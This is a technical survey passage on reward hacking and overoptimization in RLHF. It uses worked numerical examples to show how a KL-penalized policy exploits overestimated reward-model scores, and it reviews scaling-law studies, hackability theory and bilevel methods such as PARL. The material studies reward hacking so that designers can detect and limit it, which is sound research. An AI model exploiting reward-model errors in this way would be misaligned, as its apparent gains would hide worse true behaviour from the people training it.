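Let $g(y) = r(y) - u(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer $y$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the same difference, with the opposite sign, the proxy gap. An *exploitable reward gap* is an overestimate large enough to draw an optimizing policy towards the answer. Whether a gap is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

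Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt.

| | Plain answer | Better answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| True utility | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The reward model scores two answers exactly right and is off by 10 points on the third. The reference policy gives the third answer once in 1,000 times, so the mean squared error under that policy is $0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.1$. The reward model also correctly ranks 98.9% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy, so it would look excellent on the usual accuracy test.

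The KL-penalized policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The results for several values of $\beta$ are as follows.

| Policy | Share of bad answer | Learned reward | True utility | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.1 |
| β = 3 | 0.5% | 0.158 | 0.107 | 0.5 |
| β = 2 | 1.1% | 0.208 | 0.095 | 1.1 |
| β = 1 | 11.3% | 0.767 | −0.359 | 11.3 |
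| β = 0.5 | 93.1% | 4.686 | −4.624 | 93.1 |

At first, training improves both the learned reward and the true utility, because the policy gives the better answer more often. True utility peaks near $\beta = 3$ and has lost almost all of its gain by $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 1$ the policy is much worse than the one it started from, but a designer watching only the learned reward would see it rise steadily from 0.10 to 0.77.

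The reward model did not change, but its mean squared error rose from 0.1 to 11.3 because the policy now gives the bad answer 113 times as often.

If all other answers score about the same, an answer with a small reference probability $p$ makes up more than half of the policy's output once its lead exceeds about $\beta\log(1/p)$. For $p = 0.001$ that threshold is $6.9\beta$, so a lead of 5 is below it at $\beta = 1$ but well above it at $\beta = 0.5$. A lead well below the threshold can still be harmful, since an 11% share was enough to make the policy worse than the reference.

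Underestimates are less dangerous than overestimates when a policy optimizes against the reward model. If the third answer were really worth 5 and the reward model scored it −5, the mean squared error would be the same as for the overestimate. The policy at $\beta = 1$ would miss a good answer, but its true utility would still rise from 0.104 to 0.230.

### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers had often seen policies get worse while their reward-model scores went up, but measuring this with human judges was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a fixed "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true utility. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward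 models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They then optimized against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps whichever of $n$ answers the proxy scores highest. In both cases, they measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$.

The gold score first rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves well:

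$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. By these formulas, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The score returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it still held up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

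Larger reward models withstood optimization better, and $b$ fell smoothly as they grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not help. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. If that held generally, a designer could judge a reward model by its predictions after all.

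A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that a stronger policy exploits a reward model no faster than a weaker one.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty worked like stopping training early. This agrees with the three-answer example, where a larger $\beta$ helps only by keeping the policy from moving too far. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to training settings.

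Random noise in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the learned reward equals the true utility plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true utility on average, so the gains are smaller than the learned reward predicts but never become losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

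The gold model made these measurements affordable, but it was the same general kind of model as the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that people would notice. The experiments also don't measure the difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they really want.

### What later work changed

The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. DPO and similar methods don't use one, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the formula's fit may be weak evidence for its logarithm.

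The amount of data was harder to fit into the picture. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use.

Their argument treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, even with perfect information about quality. The comparisons provide no information about answers that weren't compared, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. Even the best of $2M$ answers would be only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above average. The lower of these two limits applies.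 A designer should therefore let $K$ grow with $\log M$, since a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak for that proxy, though it was stronger for the larger ones. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%.

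These experiments chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. That may matter, because training seems to use its KL divergence poorly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain in the reward used for training, for a policy that fully solves the KL-penalized problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)\big].$$

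In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.49 and 0.17, and the learned reward rises by 0.66. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit at every distance. PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings. Gao and colleagues had also noticed that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get similar results. A designer who relies on the closed-form solution may therefore predict the wrong policy.

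### Low average error without low loss

In principle, a designer could avoid all this by making the reward model's average error small enough, if every answer has reference probability at least $p_{\min} > 0$. With a mean squared error of $\delta$, the reward model is off by at most $\sqrt{\delta/p_{\min}}$ on any answer. By the bound in the first section, the policy that maximizes the learned reward then loses at most twice that.

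But with $p_{\min} = 0.001$, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a mean squared error of 0.0000025, which is 40,000 times smaller than in the example. Most answers a language model can write have probabilities far below one in 1,000, so in practice the error can't be made small enough for the guarantee to hold.

No fixed average error is safe for every reference policy, either, even with a KL penalty, if rewards are unbounded. If the bad answer is ten times rarer, coming up once in 10,000 answers, and the mean squared error stays at 0.1, the error on that answer can be $\sqrt{0.1/0.0001} \approx 31.6$, for instance a score of 15.8 for an answer worth −15.8. At $\beta = 1$ its weight grows by a factor of $e^{15.8}$, about 7 million, and it makes up over 99% of the policy's output. As an answer gets rarer, the error that a fixed average allows grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$, and the answer's weight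 in the policy grows exponentially with that error.

Capping the reward limits the damage from its errors. If scores span at most 10 points and $\beta = 1$, optimization can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the misscored answers together came up less than once in a million times before optimization, they make up at most 2.2% of the output afterward. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{100}$, so the cap offers no real protection.

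Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression for what the errors cost. Let $w_r(y) = \pi_r(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training on $r$ changes an answer's probability, and let $w_u$ be the same factor for training on the true utility. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(u,\; w_u - w_r\big).$$

The left side compares two trained policies, but the right side is a covariance under the reference policy, so anyone who could score the true utility of sampled answers could estimate the loss before training anything. In the example at $\beta = 1$, training on the true utility would give 0.230, so the loss is 0.589. Nearly all of it comes from the bad answer, for which $w_r$ is 113 and $w_u$ is 0.006. But a sample of 1,000 reference answers has a 37% chance of not containing that answer, and the estimate would then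 show no loss.

They also prove that, for bounded rewards, the loss is at most

$$C_\beta \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(u)} \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g^2]}.$$

The last factor is the root of the mean squared error, so for a fixed $\beta$ and a fixed range of rewards, reducing the average error reduces the worst possible loss. But the constant $C_\beta$ can be large. In the example, the other two factors multiply to 0.107, so $C_\beta$ has to be at least 5.5 at $\beta = 1$ and at least 47 at $\beta = 0.5$.

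Bradley–Terry training doesn't control the squared error directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that $g$ can grow without limit even when the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum. Some of this growth is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the loss nor the policy, but wrong score differences do matter. For instance, if labelers always prefer one answer to another, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, and a larger difference has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$.

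### Can a proxy be safe to optimize?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stronger requirement than a small average loss. It calls a pair of rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy to another within the set can raise the expected value of one reward while lowering that of the other. If a proxy and the true utility are unhackable, no policy change within that set that raises the proxy's expected value can lower the expected true utility.

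One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot picks a set of rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because a set with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

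Even the first proxy is hackable if the robot can act randomly. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, the owner gets a value of 1.5 and the proxy score is 0.5. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the owner's value to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every small change to it, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them is constant there. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Two linear functions that aren't rescaled versions of each other have level lines with different slopes, so some direction raises one function and lowers the other. Keeping only policies that score nearly as well as possible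 on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

Finite sets of policies more often allow a nontrivial unhackable proxy. Under the original theorem, one exists for any finite set with at least two different policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version. If the set has exactly two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, and none of these gives an interesting unhackable proxy. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line.

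Since a language model can shift its probabilities in any direction, a learned reward model is almost certainly hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers can't safely optimize such rewards, though they add that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The three-answer reward is hackable, but training with $\beta = 3$ still improves true utility. Lowering $\beta$ moves the trained policy along a single curve through the space of policies, and the result depends on where it stops. A designer who anticipates the stopping point can accept a hackable reward if the policy won't reach the part of the curve where the learned reward and true utility disagree.

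*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable standard too restrictive. It instead defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and hacking as optimizing such a proxy in a way that leads to a policy worse than the reference. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.56. By this definition, the policy at $\beta = 1$ is hacking and the policy at $\beta = 2$ barely isn't.

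Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst that can happen for a known correlation $\rho$. Let $\tilde r$ be the learned reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $\sigma_u$ be the standard deviation of the true utility there. For any policy that gives only answers the reference policy could give,

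$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u] \;\ge\; \sigma_u\Big(\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ under the reference policy. This distance penalizes large increases in rare answers much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example, the bound gives a gain of 0.013 at $\beta = 3$ and a loss of 0.453 at $\beta = 1$, which are exactly the changes that occur. With only three answers, just two true utilities fit the correlation, and the example has the worse one.

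Liu and colleagues train policies to maximize this lower bound. In their experiments, the policies had better worst-case results than those trained with an earlier method that penalized a similar distance. But the designer needs to know $\rho$. A sample of 500 reference answers would miss the bad answer 61% of the time, and the measured correlation would then be 1.

### The case for fitting separately

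None of this proves that a designer should account for the policy's response when training the reward model. Statisticians and operations researchers have studied the same choice in other settings. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of using data to make a decision. *Estimate-then-optimize* fits a model by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible, and then takes the decision that would be best if the model were true. Ordinary RLHF is a form of this method. *Integrated estimation-optimization* instead picks the model whose recommended decision would have done best on the data.

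Suppose a shop has to decide how many items to stock, and each missed sale costs nine times as much as each leftover item. The best stock level then covers demand 90% of the time. The owner assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. If the owner fits the distribution first, they estimate the mean and stock 2.3 times that amount. With the integrated method, they stock the amount that would have cost least in the past, which is the level that would have covered demand 90% of the time.

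If demand really is exponential, both methods approach the right answer, but the integrated one is slower because it mostly uses how often demand exceeded a high level, while the other method estimates the mean from every observation. In large samples, the integrated method's expected excess cost is about 70% higher.

Now suppose demand is actually spread evenly between 0 and 200. Its mean is 100, so the owner who fits an exponential distribution stocks 230 items, more than customers will ever buy, and more data doesn't help. The integrated method settles on the correct number, 180.

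Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Their measure is *regret*, the expected cost of a decision minus the expected cost of the best one. Separate fitting has the advantage under these conditions:

1. The model class contains the true distribution of the data.
2. The data are independent draws from that distribution, and the sample grows without limit.
3. The best parameters and the best decision are unique, and the likelihood and the expected cost curve strictly around them.
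4. The expected cost and the recommended decision change smoothly with the parameters.
5. Errors in computing the solution shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size.

There are also technical conditions on exchanging averages and derivatives. Together, these assumptions imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has variables. Regret then shrinks like $1/n$ for both methods. In the limit, separate fitting is no more likely than integrated fitting to have a scaled regret above any given threshold. The proof uses the facts that regret is a quadratic function of the parameter error near the optimum and that maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples.

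If the model class doesn't contain the truth, the ranking reverses. The regret of each method approaches a constant, and the constant for integrated fitting is never larger. This result requires only consistent estimates, unique optima and continuity. In experiments with stocking and investment problems, Elmachtoub and colleagues saw similar patterns in smaller samples.

### Does RLHF meet the conditions?

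Idealized RLHF meets the smoothness condition because the KL-penalized policy changes smoothly with the reward. When $\beta$ is small, though, the policy responds so steeply to the reward that a quadratic approximation may not describe the regret well until the sample is enormous.

The model class is a bigger problem. A single set of scores may not fit labelers with different tastes, and the reward network can be too limited to represent the right scores. The three-answer example shows how this can hurt even with unlimited data. Suppose the answers have zero, one and five extra paragraphs, and the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its number of extra paragraphs by a weight $\theta$. Labelers compare random pairs of answers from the reference policy and choose according to Bradley–Terry with the true utilities.

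Maximum likelihood gives $\theta = 0.744$, because most comparisons are between the first two answers and one extra paragraph helps. At $\beta = 1$, the resulting policy has a true utility of 0.002, compared with 0.094 for the reference policy. A designer who chose $\theta$ for its effect on the policy would pick about 0.31 and get a true utility of 0.107.

Anticipation helps here, but the designer could get the same gain more easily by keeping the fitted weight and raising $\beta$ to 2.4, because the policy depends only on $\theta/\beta$. Choosing $\beta$ or a stopping point by testing the policy's true utility is a simple way to account for the policy's response without changing the reward model. A better reward model would help more than either adjustment. If it could score each answer separately, maximum likelihood would recover the true utilities up to a constant, and the policy would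 reach 0.230 at $\beta = 1$.

Large networks come closer to that ideal, but their fit may not be unique. It is harmless for many settings of a network's weights to give the same scores, but it matters if the data leave the scores themselves undetermined, as happens for answers that never appear in a comparison. Even when the model class contains the true reward and unlimited data would identify it, a realistic sample may be too small. A set of 500 random pairs would include the bad answer about once. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on a plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail under Bradley–Terry with linear rewards. A pessimistic version, which lowers rewards that the data leave uncertain, succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

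RLHF therefore looks more like the case that favors integrated fitting. But the shop could use that method because it knew what missed sales and leftovers cost, so it could calculate from past demand how any stock level would have done. In RLHF, nobody has a formula for the true utility. Old comparisons provide little information about answers that only the trained policy gives, and reweighting them to match that policy would mean counting the rare bad answer 113 times. Methods that train the reward through the policy's response need fresh judgments of what the policy produces, or a substitute for them.

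Separate fitting also gives the designer a reward model that isn't tied to one policy. An integrated fit corrects for how a particular follower responds at a particular $\beta$. In the paragraph-counting example, the weight of 0.31 is right only at $\beta = 1$. If an engineer later reused that reward model at $\beta = 0.3$, the bad answer would make up about 13% of the output and true utility would fall to about −0.44, far below the reference.

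## Learning the reward through the policy's response: PARL and its successors

A designer can repeat RLHF in a loop, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers each time. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that this loop still ignores part of how the policy responds to the reward. Each time the reward model is refit, the latest comparisons are treated as fixed, although a different reward model would have produced a different policy and therefore different comparisons.

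In PARL, the designer leads by choosing the reward model's parameters $\nu$, and a policy with parameters $\theta$ follows. The reward model's score depends on how well it predicts people's choices between outputs of the policy that it induces:

$$\max_{\nu}\; G(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\rho(\cdot\,;\,\theta^*(\nu))}\big[\ell_\nu(z)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_\theta V(\nu,\theta).$$

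Here $z$ is a comparison, consisting of two outputs and the labeler's choice between them, and $\rho(z;\theta)$ is its probability under policy $\theta$. The score $\ell_\nu(z)$ is the log-probability that reward model $\nu$ assigns to that choice under Bradley–Terry, and $V(\nu,\theta)$ is the policy's expected reward. The score is never above zero, and it is $\log\tfrac12 \approx -0.693$ when the model considers either choice equally likely.

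### Deriving the hypergradient

The parameters $\nu$ enter $G$ in two places, through the predictions and through the policy that generates the comparisons. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla G(\nu) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu \ell_\nu(z)\big]}_{\text{prediction term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\nu(z)\,\nabla_\nu \log\rho(z;\theta^*(\nu))\big]}_{\text{response term}}.$$

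The prediction term is the usual gradient for training a reward model. Ordinary RLHF uses only this term, even when it keeps collecting new comparisons. The response term measures how changing the reward would affect the score by changing the policy, and therefore the pairs that people compare.

Labelers' habits and the environment don't depend on $\nu$, so the response term only requires knowing how the policy's own probabilities change. By the chain rule, that comes down to $\nabla_\nu\theta^*$, the rate at which the best response moves as the reward changes. Nobody has a formula for $\theta^*(\nu)$ in general, but its derivative follows from the fact that it is optimal:

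1. At a best response, the policy's objective has zero slope: $\nabla_\theta V(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)) = 0$.
2. This holds for every $\nu$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\nu$ is also zero: $\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V + \nabla_\nu\theta^*\,\nabla^2_\theta V = 0$.
3. Solving for the unknown gives $\nabla_\nu\theta^* = -\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}$.

The matrix $\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V$ measures how strongly a change in the reward pushes on each policy parameter. The Hessian $\nabla^2_\theta V$ measures how sharply the policy's objective curves at its peak. The same push moves the policy further when the peak is flatter.

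A policy that chooses between two answers under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives a simple example of the formula. Let the reference policy give both answers equally often, let the rewards be $\nu$ and 0, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of the first answer, whose probability is then $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The slope of the policy's objective is $p(1-p)(\nu-\beta\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta=\nu/\beta$. At that point the push (the derivative of the slope with respect to $\nu$) is $p(1-p)$ and the Hessian is $-\beta p(1-p)$. The formula therefore gives $d\theta/d\nu=1/\beta$, which matches the derivative of the closed-form solution $\theta=\nu/\beta$.

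PARL's policy has no KL penalty. With $\beta=0$ and a positive $\nu$, the slope never reaches zero, because giving the better answer slightly more often always yields a small gain. The policy therefore has no finite best response to differentiate.

The Hessian's size is another obstacle. It has a row and a column for every policy parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries.

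### A-PARL and its guarantee

The algorithm, A-PARL, replaces the exact best response with an approximate one. For each reward update $t$, it does the following:

1. Train the policy on the current reward for $K$ gradient steps.
2. Sample trajectories (complete records of states and actions) from this policy and compare them.
3. Compute the hypergradient as if the policy were already the best response.
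4. Move the reward parameters a small step along that hypergradient.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that after $T$ reward updates, the average squared length of the true hypergradient is at most a constant divided by $T$. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small changes in the reward no longer improve the score, though that point may be far from the best reward.

The proof sets $K=t+1$, so the policy trains longer before each reward update. The policy's error shrinks by a constant factor with every training step, which keeps the sum of the errors bounded. On this schedule, 1,000 reward updates take about 500,000 policy updates.

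The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy and the objective change smoothly, that the best response is unique, and that the Hessian's eigenvalues all stay away from zero so that its inverse exists. It also assumes that the algorithm has exact gradients and second derivatives, although in practice it can only estimate them from samples.

Another assumption, the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*, requires the squared slope of the policy's objective to be at least some fixed multiple of the gap between the policy's current value and the best value. This prevents training from becoming very slow while the policy is still far from the best value. Chakraborty and colleagues say that common policies satisfy the condition. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, disagree, and note that researchers have established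 only a weaker version in which the multiple can vary with the policy.

For the two-answer policy with no KL penalty and rewards of 1 and 0, the squared slope is $p^2(1-p)^2$ and the gap is $1-p$, so their ratio is $p^2(1-p)$. The ratio is 0.125 when the policy gives the better answer half the time, but less than 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time, and it approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. Because the ratio has no positive lower bound, the guarantee doesn't cover even this simple case unless something stops the policy from becoming nearly deterministic.

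### Experiments with simulated teachers

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots. In Walker, a two-legged figure must move forward without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm must open a door or press a button whose position varies. Simulated teachers compared pairs of trajectories according to the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added to make their judgments more like people's.

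The main baseline was PEBBLE, which also learns a reward from comparisons during training but has no response term. A stronger baseline added SURF, which uses unlabeled and augmented data to get more out of each comparison. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL earned more true reward than either baseline and needed up to 63% fewer samples. It came close to matching an agent trained directly on the true reward. After half a million steps in DoorOpen, the A-PARL agent opened the door while the PEBBLE agent got stuck.

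The comparison with PEBBLE is a fair test of the response term, since all the methods shared the same settings. The one with SURF is weaker because Chakraborty and colleagues limited how much augmented data SURF could use, and they acknowledge that more could have improved it considerably. They also used first-order approximations in some of their work, so the theorem about exact derivatives doesn't fully explain the results.

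### A better score without better answers

PARL accounts for the policy's response when training the reward model, but its objective is still prediction. The formula for $G$ implies that this can move the learned reward away from the true reward.

If the reward model already matches the true utility, it predicts labels as well as possible and the prediction term is zero, but the response term usually isn't. Even a perfect model scores lower on pairs of equally good answers, because labelers split evenly between them, than on pairs where one answer is clearly worse. The hypergradient therefore favors any change in the reward that makes the policy produce more pairs with one clearly worse answer.

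For example, suppose a policy can write good answers, worth 2, and bad answers, worth 0, each in so many wordings that it never repeats itself. The reference policy writes both kinds equally often. Labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they choose a good answer over a bad one 88% of the time. The reward model scores good answers $d$ higher than bad ones, and the policy is the KL-penalized best response, which writes a good answer with probability $p=\sigma(d/\beta)$.

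A pair contains one answer of each kind with probability $2p(1-p)$, and any other pair scores $-0.693$ whatever the reward model predicts. The leader's score is therefore

$$G(d) = -\log 2 + 2p(1-p)\,\big[\log 2 - C(d)\big],$$

where $C(d)$ is the average loss on mixed pairs. $C(d)$ is smallest at the true lead, $d=2$. But $2p(1-p)$ is largest when half the answers are bad, so the best score comes from a smaller lead.

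| β | Reward | Lead of good answers | Share of good answers | Leader's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True utility | 2 | 88% | −0.624 | 1.76 |
| 1 | Best for PARL's objective | 1.08 | 75% | −0.590 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | True utility | 2 | 98% | −0.682 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | Best for PARL's objective | 0.65 | 79% | −0.627 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | True utility | 2 | nearly 100% | −0.693 | 2.00 |
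| 0.1 | Best for PARL's objective | 0.15 | 82% | −0.677 | 1.63 |

The reward that scores best on PARL's objective understates how much better the good answers are, so the policy still produces enough bad answers to make comparisons easy. At $\beta=0.1$, using the true utility as the reward leads to an almost perfect policy, but it gets about the worst score on this objective that a truthful reward model can get.

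Ordinary maximum likelihood fitting does better here because, with enough comparisons, it recovers the true lead of 2 from any policy that produces both kinds of answer. Anticipating the policy's response makes the outcome worse because the designer does so for the wrong purpose.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the same problem in a content recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change users hidden when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. By that definition, ordinary RLHF hides the incentive by treating the comparisons as fixed, and PARL's response term reveals it.

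PARL can still improve on the starting policy. In the example, even the distorted reward raises true utility above the reference policy's value of 1, and the robots in the experiments improved at their tasks. The incentive may matter little early on, when the reward model is still inaccurate and the prediction term is large. It should matter more as the reward model becomes more accurate.

### True utility as the leader's objective

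Chakraborty and colleagues define their bilevel method, PARL, for any utility the designer can compute from trajectories, so the leader doesn't have to predict preferences. They treat RLHF as a special case. In another example, the designer chooses where to put a workbench so that a robot arm uses little energy when it carries parts there.

*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) covers both kinds of objective. In its version of reward shaping, the agent trains on an adjustable reward, and the designer judges the resulting policy by its return in the original task. In its version of RLHF, the designer judges the reward by how well it predicts preferences.

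When the objective is true utility, the prediction term disappears because the utility of an output doesn't depend on the reward parameters. The response term is then the whole hypergradient, and following it moves the reward toward making better outputs more common. In the example with good and bad answers, the best lead is the largest possible one, or exactly 2 if the designer's objective also subtracts the KL penalty.

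The algorithm PGRD also did this for agents that plan only a few steps ahead, but it could observe the true utility as the agent acted. People's comparisons can stand in for that utility if they measure quality instead of predictability. For instance, labelers could compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer to the same prompt, and the designer could maximize how often the policy wins. Under Bradley–Terry, replacing a bad answer with a good one always raises that win rate, so keeping bad answers has no benefit.

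### Doing without the inverse Hessian

Most papers after PARL kept the bilevel problem and tried to solve it with less computation or sounder methods. General bilevel problems are hard in the worst case, so these methods are also designed to find points where the hypergradient is small.

Shen and colleagues let an algorithm adjust the reward and the policy together. Instead of requiring a best response, they charge for falling short of one:

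$$\max_{\nu,\theta}\; G(\nu,\theta) - \lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'}V(\nu,\theta') - V(\nu,\theta)\Big].$$

The bracket is the shortfall, the reward that the policy gives up by not responding optimally. The gradient of this expression contains no second derivatives, but the method still has to approximate the best response in an inner loop. To keep the shortfall below $\delta$, $\lambda$ must be at least of order $1/\delta$, and the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. An alternative penalty, based on the Bellman error (a state-by-state check of optimality), needs a $\lambda$ of order only $1/\sqrt\delta$.

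Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, use a related method that shows how first derivatives can replace the Hessian. It trains one policy, $\theta^*$, on the reward alone and another, $\theta_\lambda$, on the reward plus a small multiple $1/\lambda$ of the leader's objective. The hypergradient is then approximately

$$\nabla_\nu G(\nu,\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\,\big[\nabla_\nu V(\nu,\theta_\lambda) - \nabla_\nu V(\nu,\theta^*)\big].$$

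If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\nabla_\nu V$ is how much of each feature a policy collects. When the nudged policy collects more of a feature than the ordinary policy does, raising that feature's weight should move the policy in the direction the leader wants.

In the two-answer model with $\beta=1$, let the reward's lead be 1 and let the leader's objective be the true utility, with values 2 and 0. The exact hypergradient is 0.393, and the approximation gives 0.375 with $\lambda=10$ and 0.391 with $\lambda=100$. But at $\lambda=100$ the two policies differ by only 0.4 percentage points. Measuring that difference to within a tenth of its size by counting answers would take about 2.6 million independent samples from each policy.

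In mainly theoretical work, Gaur and colleagues prove convergence for policies and rewards that are neural networks. They assume weak gradient domination, which roughly rules out getting stuck at bad local optima. The number of samples needed grows like $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks, so an error ten times smaller takes about 3,000 times as many.

Yang and colleagues return to the hypergradient, but get the policy's response from a different equation. They give the policy a bonus for randomness, which makes its best response unique. The state values under that response satisfy a fixed-point equation, and differentiating it gives an inverse that always exists when the discount factor is below 1. The method needs neither a convex policy problem nor second derivatives. Its theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, though the experiments include Atari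 games.

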